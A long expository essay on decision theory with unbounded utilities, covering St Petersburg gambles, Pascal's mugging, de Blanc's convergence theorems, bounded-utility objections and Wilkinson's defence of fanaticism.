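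This approach gives up strict dominance, since adding a unit to every outcome of an infinitely valuable game doesn't change its value. Kennaway also accepts that Savage's ordinary Sure Thing Principle fails for infinite games. One commenter objects that people can give some probability to games like Pasadena and have preferences about them, so a theory that excludes these games ignores part of what people believe and want. Kennaway answers that no system can satisfy every reasonable-looking condition and also cover every conceivable game.

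### Ranking by stochastic dominance alone

The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a weaker requirement on rational preferences, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

By itself, this rule is very permissive. It doesn't require an agent to prefer an even chance of 3 units or nothing to a sure 1 unit, because the sure option is more likely to yield at least 1. But an agent that cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything its choice doesn't affect, and this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't.

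Suppose the value of the rest of the world is equally likely to be above or below zero. It has a 1/4 chance of being above 10, a 1/8 chance of being above 20, and so on, with the same pattern below zero. The table gives the chance that the total value, including the result of the choice, is above each level.

| Option | Above −20 | Above 0 | Above 20 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 unit | 88.3% | 53.3% | 13.4% | under 1 in 10³⁰ |
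| Even chance of 3 units or nothing | 88.7% | 54.7% | 13.9% | under 1 in 10³⁰ |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million units | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | about 1 in a million |

The even chance of 3 units is now more likely than the sure unit to reach any given level of value, so the agent must prefer it, as an expected-utility maximiser would. The one-in-a-million gamble has an expected value of 10 units, but neither it nor the sure unit dominates the other, so the agent may choose either. The agent may also refuse to give up a large sure sum for a St Petersburg ticket.

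Christiano's proof doesn't apply to Tarsney's agent, because the agent doesn't satisfy the proof's condition of unbounded utilities. Once the prizes are far larger than the background uncertainty, an even chance of the next prize or nothing no longer dominates getting the previous prize for certain. With the background in the table, for example, an even chance of 3,000 units or nothing doesn't dominate a sure 1,000, because it is much less likely to bring the total above 500.

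The drawback is that many pairs of options have no ranking, and which pairs are ranked depends on facts unrelated to the choice. If the agent learned almost exactly how much value there was in the rest of the world, it would no longer have to prefer the even chance of 3 units to the sure 1. It seems odd that learning about a distant galaxy could remove that requirement.

### An orthodox theory without the countable principle

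Goodsell wants to keep as much of standard decision theory as possible. In his theory, every number is the utility of some outcome, and the agent can compare any two gambles. The agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy stochastic dominance and Savage's ordinary Sure Thing Principle. Goodsell gives up only the countable version of that principle, and proves that the remaining principles are consistent with each other.

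The proof relies on a way of comparing gambles that uses only finite numbers. We cap all gains at some level t and all losses at −t, which gives every gamble a finite expected utility. One gamble is better than another if its capped expected utility is higher for every sufficiently large t. Tickets X and Z are equal at every cap because their odds are the same. A ticket whose smallest prize is 4 instead of 2 has an expected utility 1 higher than an ordinary ticket's at every cap of 4 or more.

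This method leaves some pairs unranked. For example, as the cap rises, the value of gamble G, with prizes of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, keeps swinging between 1/6 and 1/3, so it never stays above or below a sure 1/4. Goodsell uses a standard tool from mathematical logic to show that the missing rankings can be added without contradiction.

He gives up the countable principle and so accepts the situation that gets Lin into trouble, in which one gamble is better than another even though the agent will prefer the worse gamble whatever the outcome of the better one.

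His theory also doesn't guarantee that gambles with expected utilities are ranked by them. The gamble that pays n if the first head comes on toss n has an expected value of 2. Any cap on its payoffs lowers that value, so the method of capping ranks the gamble below a sure 2. Goodsell shows that one could add the full expected utility rule to his theory without contradiction, but he is suspicious of the rule because the most natural argument for it relies on the countable principle.

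He is more sympathetic to adding symmetry principles to his theory. Under these principles, adding the same number to every prize in two gambles, or multiplying every prize by the same positive number, shouldn't change which gamble is better. Multiplying every prize by −1 should reverse the order. The principles don't follow from his theory but are consistent with it, and he returned to them in a 2025 paper.

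They are strong enough to give G an exact value. G pays 1 if the first toss is heads. Otherwise it pays −2 times what a fresh round of G would pay. Suppose G were better than a sure 1/4. Multiplying by −2 reverses the order, so −2 times G would be worse than a sure −1/2. An even chance of 1 or −2 times G would then be worse than an even chance of 1 or −1/2, which is worth 1/4. But the first of these gambles is G itself, so G would be both better and worse than 1/4, which is a contradiction. A parallel argument shows that G can't be worse than 1/4. Since the theory ranks every pair, G must be worth exactly 1/4, which is halfway between 0 and 1/2, the values that the two ways of grouping its prizes suggested.

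Goodsell describes some results of this kind as fairly shocking, and a gamble with no well-defined expected utility does seem unlikely to have an exact price. The symmetry also has limits. An even chance of a ticket with doubled prizes is worse than one ordinary ticket, though one might expect them to be equally good. Both give the same chances of winning 4, 8, 16 and so on, but the ordinary ticket gives a half chance of winning 2 where the other gives a half chance of nothing.

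### Infinite numbers as values

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* gives infinite sums values in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. The usual rules of arithmetic still apply. The first n prizes of a St Petersburg ticket contribute n to its expected utility. If we let n be a particular infinite number, ω, the whole ticket is worth ω. If we add 1 to every prize, the first n contribute n + 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the ticket is worth ω + 1 minus an infinitely small amount. The ticket with the higher prizes is therefore worth more, whereas the two tickets are equal in Kennaway's theory.

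Russell and Isaacs's argument about fair prices still applies. Suppose an outcome had a utility of exactly ω. It would be better than every prize on the ticket, so by dominance it should be better than the ticket, yet both have a value of ω. The conflict is clearer with an outcome whose utility is the square root of ω. That utility is also infinite, so the outcome is better than every prize, but it is smaller than ω, so the outcome ranks below the ticket.

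A defender of hyperreal values could answer that no outcome has infinite utility and that numbers like ω only measure the value of gambles. The ranking would then be consistent with dominance, but ω would no longer be a utility in the usual sense, because no outcome would be worth that much. Russell and Isaacs would regard this as conceding their point.

Tickets X, Y and Z cause a further difficulty. If we list each ticket's prizes in order of size, all three tickets are worth ω. But X is also an even chance of 2 or twice what Z pays, which suggests a value of ω + 1. The same is true of Y, and the higher value fits the fact that X and Y together always pay 2 more than two copies of Z. Anyone who uses hyperreal values has to choose between these calculations. Valuing all three tickets at ω means that the value of a combination of gambles is not always the sum of their separate values, while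 valuing X at ω + 1 means that two tickets with the same odds of each prize can differ in value.

Hyperreal values also don't protect Lin from exploitation, because she values a ticket with an unknown result at ω, which is still more than she values any ticket whose result she knows.

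## Pascal's mugging and the ceiling as an answer to it

The St Petersburg game needs an endless list of prizes with known odds. Pascal's mugging causes similar trouble with a single finite prize, offered by a stranger who has no proof that he can deliver it.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the computer simulation we supposedly live in to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, which is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if we multiply that many deaths by any probability we could write out in full, the expected number of deaths still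 seems to matter more than five dollars.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents, or 100 livres, the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal refuses again because he finds this promise much harder to believe than the first.

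The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes at 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10¹⁶ extra happy days would be a fair exchange. The mugger promises 10¹⁸, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth. Pascal maximises expected happy days and puts no ceiling on their value, so he hands over the wallet.

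Because Pascal's utility has no ceiling, a large enough prize can outweigh any fixed doubt that the mugger will keep his promise. If Pascal had put the probability at 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² extra days of life, for an expected gain of 100 days. Pascal was safe while his doubt grew with the prize, but he lost his wallet once he assigned the same probability to every promise.

### Why the prize doesn't have to be infinite

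The historical Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth more than anything on earth. A common reply is that some other god might reward unbelief. Both options then have infinite expected value, so the calculation favours neither.

Finite prizes don't cancel so easily. Suppose paying the mugger has a probability of 1.001 × 10⁻³⁰ of saving N lives and a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of killing N people. The difference is only 10⁻³³, but if N is 10⁵⁰, paying saves a net 10¹⁷ lives in expectation. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the two probabilities would not be exactly equal, because what the mugger says is at least slight evidence of what he will do.

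Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better too. An agent that accepts finite offers of this kind can therefore hardly refuse infinite ones. A reckless agent would still turn down any particular finite offer if it had enough doubt about the prize, but it would turn down an infinite offer only if it were certain that the prize was impossible.

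### How numbers outgrow doubt

Pascal could have let his doubt keep growing. Yudkowsky worries that doubt grows too slowly under Solomonoff induction, a standard formal method of assigning probabilities. Before any evidence comes in, this method halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis.

This is a strict rule for moderately large numbers. A program of 332 bits has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If someone offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, we can reasonably answer that the story, with its magic powers and other universe, would take more than 332 bits to spell out. But if the offer is a googolplex of lives (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), the same answer requires a program of more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, even though a googolplex can be defined in a few words. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If adding an arrow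 to 3↑↑3 takes ten bits, it makes the hypothesis about 1,000 times less probable but turns 7.6 trillion into a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high.

For this reason Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's prize is too small to show the real problem. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, so he would give Bostrom's mugger nothing.

Yudkowsky was thinking about artificial intelligence. A person would laugh at the mugger and act on the most likely explanation, which is that he wants five dollars. But for a program built to multiply probabilities by utilities, a tiny chance of affecting 3↑↑↑↑3 lives could outweigh everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

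### De Blanc's theorem

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes the problem as separate from the paradoxes of infinity, because the mugger offers nothing infinite. This is true of a single offer, but an agent that considers every possible offer of this kind must add up infinitely many expected utilities, and the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the sum may be undefined.

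De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the world as an unknown function that takes a number (the agent's choice) and returns another (the outcome). The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and these probabilities never fall below a positive floor that some program can calculate. Its utility function is computable and unbounded. The expected utility of the new input is then undefined. The proof takes five steps:

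1. Number all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program numbered n or lower gives for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish.
2. No computable function stays above B forever. If one did, adding a constant would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. We could then write a program that finds its own number, m, and outputs F(m). B(m) would be at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
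3. Turn each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis repeats the known results for the old inputs. For the new input, it gives an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in size as the program's output.
4. The floor under these hypotheses' probabilities is computable, so one divided by the floor is computable too. By step 2, B overtakes it infinitely often. Each time, the hypothesis's probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1 in size.
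5. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more never settles on a finite value.

If utility is bounded, the sum always converges, because the probabilities add up to 1. A computable utility function therefore gives every option an expected utility in this setting exactly when it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses between policies by their expected utility. The agent's utility depends on the infinite sequence of its perceptions. If the utility function is computable and unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the function is also unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Paying the mugger and ignoring him are both policies, so the agent cannot choose between them by comparing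 expected utilities. The problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent already gives some probability to worlds in which its smallest action has enormous effects.

The case of de Blanc's agent makes it harder to defend unbounded utility by excluding gambles that lack a finite expected utility, because all of the agent's acts are gambles of this kind. Wakker's version of Savage's theory covers only acts with finite expected utility, so it covers none of the agent's acts.

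De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute. Its utility could also depend on the world itself instead of its perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions philosophically questionable, since it resembles caring about how one perceives one's family and friends instead of the people themselves. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover agents that care about the world directly, though he thinks the argument might extend to some of them. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution.

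### What the mugger can offer under a ceiling

Suppose an agent has utility u, its utility can never exceed U, and paying the mugger costs it c. If it pays, it ends up with at most U if the mugger is honest, which has probability p, and with u − c otherwise. Paying can only be worthwhile if

p(U − u) > (1 − p)c

When p is tiny, 1 − p is approximately 1, so the agent should refuse if p(U − u), the most the offer can be worth, is less than c. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the promised prize, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

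The table applies this to Bostrom's numbers, with p = 10⁻¹⁶ and a loss of one happy day. It gives the ceiling as a distance above Pascal's present utility.

| Distance to the ceiling, in happy days | Most the offer can be worth, in days | Can the mugger get the wallet? |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (about one lifetime) | 3 × 10⁻¹² | No |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ (a million lifetimes) | 0.000003 | No |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | Yes, but only just |
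| 10¹⁸ | 100 | Yes |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | Yes |

A million lifetimes is the highest ceiling consistent with Aumann's judgement that nobody should stake a long and happy life on a one-in-a-million chance of something better. It protects Pascal from this mugger by a wide margin. But if he thought a more convincing stranger had a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, the offer could be worth 30 days of life to him, and he would pay.

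Any ceiling on utility makes expected utilities converge, but only a fairly low one stops the mugger. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that a practical ceiling looks like indifference to scale, while one so high that it takes up-arrow notation to write is in practice the same as having none. The post's author replies that their own ceiling is higher than their hopes for humanity's future, but not wildly so. Whether that is low enough depends on how believable the muggers are.

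The mugger can also ask for less, such as a coin worth a millionth of a happy day. A Pascal whose utility is capped at a million lifetimes should hand it over, because the offer can be worth three times as much. Someone who gains no utility from money above a threshold loses nothing by paying from the surplus, so any positive chance of a reward they value is enough reason to pay.

Being close to the ceiling doesn't protect an agent either. If an agent has x units of a good and its utility is x/(x + 10), the inequality implies that it will never give up one unit for a chance smaller than 1/(x + 10). With 1,000 units, it turns down any chance below 1 in 1,010. With 10²⁰ units, it would pay Bostrom's mugger for a large enough prize, because although it has little utility left to gain, it would lose even less by giving up one unit.

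Answering threats requires a floor on utility as well as a ceiling. If utility can never fall below L, avoiding the threatened harm is worth at most p(u − L). An agent that counts only unmet needs has a ceiling but no floor, so it might refuse Bostrom's mugger and still pay Yudkowsky's. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggests that agents who never give in to threats will receive fewer of them, but admits that this doesn't deal with someone who wants to mug people for its own sake. The suggestion also doesn't apply to promises.

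### Doubt about where the ceiling is

Suppose Pascal is 99.9% sure that the ceiling is a million happy days above his present utility, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is 10²⁵ days above. If he averages the two, weighted by probability, the ceiling is about 10²² days above. The mugger's offer can then be worth a million days to him, so his small doubt has removed nearly all the protection of the low ceiling.

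This calculation assumes that a happy day counts equally under both views. Pascal could instead count the whole distance from his present utility to the ceiling equally under both. A day is a millionth of that distance on the first view and almost nothing on the second. Averaged across the two views, a day is about a millionth of the distance, so the offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a day. Since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, expected utility theory alone doesn't tell him which scale to use.

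Changing the scale doesn't help someone who gives any credence to a theory with no ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas show this for a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct. They assume that each theory ranks simple prospects by expected utility, and so does the person. They also assume that if every theory the person takes seriously ranks A at least as high as B, the person does too, and that the person strictly prefers A if at least one of these theories does. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the person's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

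u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight is positive, and an unbounded function multiplied by a positive number is still unbounded, however small the number. Adding bounded functions to it doesn't give it a ceiling either. If Pascal gives an unbounded theory a weight of 10⁻²⁰, for example, the mugger can promise 10⁴⁰ happy days. The offer is then worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁴⁰ = 10,000 days, so Pascal is as reckless as he would be if he had never believed in a ceiling.

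The argument does not hold when theories cancel out exactly, as total utilitarianism and its opposite would if they had equal weight. Beckstead and Thomas set such cases aside. They find it hard to deny that we should have some credence in reckless theories, because the alternatives have serious problems of their own. But they accept that their result could count against using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty.

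One alternative, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend, is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. If Pascal mostly believes in a ceiling on utility, he would then keep his wallet. But he must ignore the other theories even when his favourite is indifferent. For example, if he mainly believes in utilitarianism, he can't let a weaker belief in the value of equality decide between two outcomes with the same total happiness.

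The argument also has less force against someone who thinks a utility function only describes preferences. They may be unsure what they want, but they are not dividing their credence between theories of what is really good. If their settled preferences have a ceiling, a theory without one gives them no reason to pay the mugger.

### Making large prizes improbable

Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can try to change the probabilities instead. The forum post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires probability multiplied by utility to stay within some limit for all events. The mugger then couldn't raise the expected value of his offer without limit. But if the axiom is applied to single outcomes, expected utilities may not converge. In the St Petersburg game, every prize contributes exactly 1 to the expected utility, and the total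 is infinite.

Expected utility can be finite without a ceiling on utility, but the products of probability and utility have to shrink fast enough to have a finite total. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example in which each planet in the universe is worth 1 unit and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Utility has no ceiling, but the expected utility is only 2. The post's author objects that this requires a very strange bias against large things.

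The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a bias. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, very few of the N can be that person. So before looking at any evidence, you should put the chance that you are in this position at roughly 1 in N. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty. The mugger's promise to save N lives is then worth about one life, whatever N is.

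One life for five dollars is still a good bargain, so Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ before the leverage penalty, the chance of saving N lives becomes 10⁻¹⁶/N, and the offer is worth an expected 10⁻¹⁶ of a life. The combination also makes the total over all hypotheses converge. It avoids de Blanc's theorem because it makes some hypotheses so improbable that their probabilities have no computable lower bound.

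Hanson's reasoning fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's mugger, who offers extra days to Pascal alone. We could apply it to days instead of people, since out of 10¹⁸ days very few can contain a decision that determines all the others. But it gives no reason for doubt if the agent cares about things that make no decisions, because someone who valued paintings for their own sake, for example, shouldn't be surprised to be a person rather than a painting.

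The main difficulty is that even strong evidence fails to persuade the listener. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers and offers to save a googolplex of lives. The listener still doesn't believe him, because no human senses could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior probability of one in a googolplex. Later a colleague finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The listener rejects these too, because they imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex of descendants.

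The penalty is harmless on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of them is around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome this, and looking around a room provides far more.

Yudkowsky also noticed that a listener who applies the penalty consistently might pay after all. If the opening in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, then under the leverage penalty alone the offer is worth a billion lives. The listener hands over five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this suspicious. He thought a sensible person who saw such a thing would reconsider the original probability, and he described the problem as wide open.

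The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* treats extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken as the most promising defence. It grants that very low prior probabilities won't remove recklessness entirely, since an agent may still accept some long shots.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The other alternative to a ceiling is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton named this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter about the St Petersburg problem. If Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, the mugger's offer in Bostrom's story is worth nothing to him.

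*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled basis for ignoring very small probabilities, because some of them violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, though the choice of cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. That assumption might be that gambles average out in the long run. If Pascal accepted an offer like Bostrom's every second for 80 years, he would have only about a 1-in-4-million chance of ever receiving the reward. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't assume that gambles are repeated, so this is a reason to reject one of their axioms, not a gap in their proof.

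Beckstead and Thomas object that if we ignore small probabilities, the value of an option depends on how finely we divide its outcomes. We can describe a sure year of happy life as one outcome with probability 1, or as a trillion slightly different years, each with a probability of one in a trillion. If we ignore probabilities below one in a billion, the second description makes the year worthless. The same problem arises with everyday risks. If driving without a seat belt adds a 1-in-2-million chance of death per trip, someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million will never wear one, although the risk over 40,000 trips is about 2%.

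Their repaired version, tail discounting, ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of the probability at each end. The agent compares prospects by what is left and uses the ends only to break ties. Dividing the happy year into a trillion versions now makes almost no difference, because only the very best and very worst of them are set aside.

The cut-off still gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. And if value has no ceiling, an agent with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would still give up any sure good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of some large enough prize.

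The next table uses Bostrom's numbers to compare the answers. It shows the most each offer could be worth, in happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day, the ceiling is a million lifetimes above Pascal's present utility, and the probability cut-off is one in a billion. In the last row, Pascal has seen something that makes the mugger's story a billion times more probable.

| Offer | No ceiling, fixed doubt | Ceiling | Complexity and leverage penalties | Cut-off, no ceiling |
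|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ days, no evidence | 100 | 0.000003 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 |
| 10³⁰ days, no evidence | 10¹⁴ | 0.000003 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 |
| 10³⁰ days, strong evidence | 10²³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10²³ |

Under all three answers, Pascal keeps his wallet when the mugger has no evidence. Once the mugger has some, the penalties still lead Pascal to refuse, even though a one-in-ten-million chance, taken at face value, would have been worth accepting. With the cut-off, Pascal goes from ignoring the mugger to being willing to give up everything he owns, and he would give up more for a larger promise. With the ceiling, he hands over the wallet but would never give up more than 3,000 days, whatever the mugger promises.

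## Cases that count against a bound

A bound on utility limits how much a mugger can take from Pascal. It also limits how much any further good can count, even in choices with ordinary odds. Several thought experiments against a bound rely on this second effect.

### A coin toss near the ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. They suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would already bring a person very close to the upper bound.

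| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 2 hours of misery |

Suppose an agent's utility for x happy years is x/(x + 10), and an hour of misery is as bad as a happy hour is good. Going from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years adds about a billionth to its utility. The second hour of misery subtracts about 0.00001, which is roughly 11,000 times as much, so the agent chooses A. In the version Beckstead and Thomas published in 2023, the extra misery lasts a single second. The agent still chooses A, because that second subtracts about three times as much utility as the extra years add.

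This case doesn't depend on a small probability, since heads and tails are equally likely. But the person lives for at least ten billion years if the coin lands heads, so Voorhoeve's doubt about whether self-interest covers such long periods applies here too. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious, and someone who agrees can say that the last 10⁸⁰ years are worth less than an hour.

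That reply is not available when the good is spread over many people. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a variant with a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings many happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In the second, heads brings vastly more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. Near the upper bound on utility, avoiding the second headache can matter more than all the additional lives.

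### A floor under suffering

The same problem arises for bad outcomes if utility has a floor. Beckstead and Thomas give this example:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has one enjoyable day |
| D | 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

If s years of suffering have a utility of −s/(s + 10), the extra suffering in D lowers utility by about a billionth. The second enjoyable day raises it by about 0.0003, so the agent chooses D. A floor on utility also makes the agent gamble with other people's suffering. It would rather take a 50% chance that 10⁸⁰ people suffer and a 50% chance that nobody does than have 10¹⁰ people suffer for certain, because the first prospect has a utility of −0.5 and the second almost −1.

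I know of no good reason to think that the ten-billionth person's suffering matters less than the first's.

Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, think further suffering matters more as a life gets worse, and many utilitarians think it matters equally. Beckstead and Thomas find little to recommend the view that it matters less. A need-based view that counts only shortfalls avoids this problem because it sets no lower bound on value, but this makes it reckless about harms.

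### A rescue improved a thousand times

The next case starts with gamble P, in which a machine saves 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle. The probability of drawing it is 0.1. In P₁ the machine saves 10,000 lives, but it has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each later gamble multiplies the main prize by 10 and lowers the number saved in a failure by one. The last column gives the expected utility for an agent whose utility for n lives saved is n/(n + 10).

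| Gamble | Saved with probability 9.9% | Saved with probability 0.1% | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.099009901 |
| P₁ | 10,000 | 999 | 0.099891188 |
| P₅ | 10⁸ | 995 | 0.099990040 |
| P₆ | 10⁹ | 994 | 0.099990039 |
| P₁₀₀₀ | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0.099000000 |

This agent prefers P to P₁₀₀₀. It would even prefer P to a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Yet each gamble in the series seems clearly better than the one before. If each really is better, then by transitivity P₁₀₀₀ is better than P.

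The agent keeps its preferences transitive by rejecting the sixth improvement. It gives up a 9.9% chance of saving 900 million more people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving 994 people instead of 995. This is harder to accept than refusing one of the devil's trades, each of which adds a risk of losing everything. A defender can say that people overlook small losses, a thousand of which add up to 1,000 lives, but the gain at the sixth step is 99 times as likely as the loss and 900 million times as large.

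### How much good there is in other galaxies

If the total value of the world has an upper bound, then the more good there already is anywhere, the less any improvement can add. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could not have trivial value just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

A smaller value doesn't change the ranking of sure outcomes, since saving two people is still better than saving one, however many good lives there are elsewhere. But it can change the ranking of gambles, so a defender can't answer that it leaves every decision the same. Suppose the agent can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 30, and the value of n good lives is n/(n + 10). If there is nobody else, the sure rescue is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If there are 1,000 good lives elsewhere, the sure rescue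 adds about 0.000097 and the gamble about 0.000143, so the agent should gamble. The gamble becomes the better choice once there are more than 20 good lives elsewhere.

One kind of function with a ceiling avoids this switch. If n lives are worth 1 − e^(−n/10), then N lives elsewhere multiply the value of every available gain by the same factor, e^(−N/10), and the ranking stays the same. But this function has no floor, and it fails in a more complicated case that Beckstead and Thomas construct, in which the distant lives are themselves uncertain:

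| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | n lives far away | nobody | nobody |
| First option | n lives far away | n lives created here | nobody |
| Second option | n lives far away and N created here | nobody | nobody |

Let p be a trillion times q, and N a trillion times n. The second option then has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives. But if n is 300, the agent with the exponential function prefers the first option. The second adds lives only where 300 already exist, so it can add at most e⁻³⁰ × p to expected utility, less than a tenth of what the first adds.

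Bounded utility can also favour options that will probably achieve nothing. In a case called Lingering Doubt, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was happy too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. They can choose an option that benefits everyone alive if the past was good, or one that benefits only a few people if it was bad. Suppose the world's total is 10,000 units if the past was good and 10 if it was bad, and the value of x units is x/(x + 10). The people are 99.9% sure that the past was good. A benefit of 0.01 units if the past was bad still has about 2.5 times the expected value of a benefit of 1 unit if it was good.

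### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that consequences like these are worse than recklessness. The paper opens with a choice between two uses of $2,000. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Most people would choose the first, but Wilkinson thinks we should distrust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

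One of Wilkinson's arguments is that multiplying every prize by the same number should not change which option is better, because the structure of the choice stays the same. The bounded utility function x/(x + 10) violates this. An agent with this function prefers a 90% chance of 2 units of value to a sure 1 unit, but prefers the sure prize once both prizes are multiplied by more than 40. Wilkinson grants that this switch would be sensible for dollars or apples, which are useful only for what they bring, but not for moral value, where each additional life should count as much as the last. Someone who treats the utility function as describing an attitude to risk can reply that caution may reasonably increase with the stakes.

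Philosophers have long objected to judging populations by their average well-being, because whether to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson turns this objection against anyone who rejects recklessness. If known facts about Egypt can change the ranking of two present options, the objection applies directly. If they can't, uncertainty about such facts can still change the ranking, because with enough uncertainty about the value of the past, a long shot stochastically dominates a sure good. This holds even for someone who would refuse the long shot if they knew how the past went.

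Suppose that person is uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley and could learn the truth through years of research. Oddly, they must accept the long shot until they do the research, even though they know they would refuse it whatever they found.

An agent that maximises bounded utility avoids this second problem. Its expected utility now is the average of what it would be after each possible discovery, so if it accepts the long shot while uncertain, it would still accept it after at least one possible discovery. It still faces the original objection because its choice depends on what happened in the Indus Valley.

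Kosonen sets out a reply by Russell that applies the argument to reckless agents too. A reckless agent that respects stochastic dominance can foresee changing its mind whatever it learns. Lin, for example, expects to trade away her St Petersburg ticket once she knows what it pays. Russell also shows that stochastic dominance conflicts with the general principle that distant events unaffected by a choice never matter to it, in cases where the results of nearby and distant St Petersburg games are linked.

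In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) maintains that the argument survives objections from Russell and Goodsell. Even if Russell is right, the problem is worse for bounded utility, because distant events can change a bounded agent's choice between saving 10 people and an even chance of saving 30, whereas Russell's conflict requires gambles with infinitely many prizes.

### Whether the utility function is up for grabs

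Yudkowsky has remarked that the utility function is not up for grabs. If the value someone places on saving lives grows without limit as the number of lives increases, adopting a bound would not solve their problem, because they would then be pursuing something other than what they care about.

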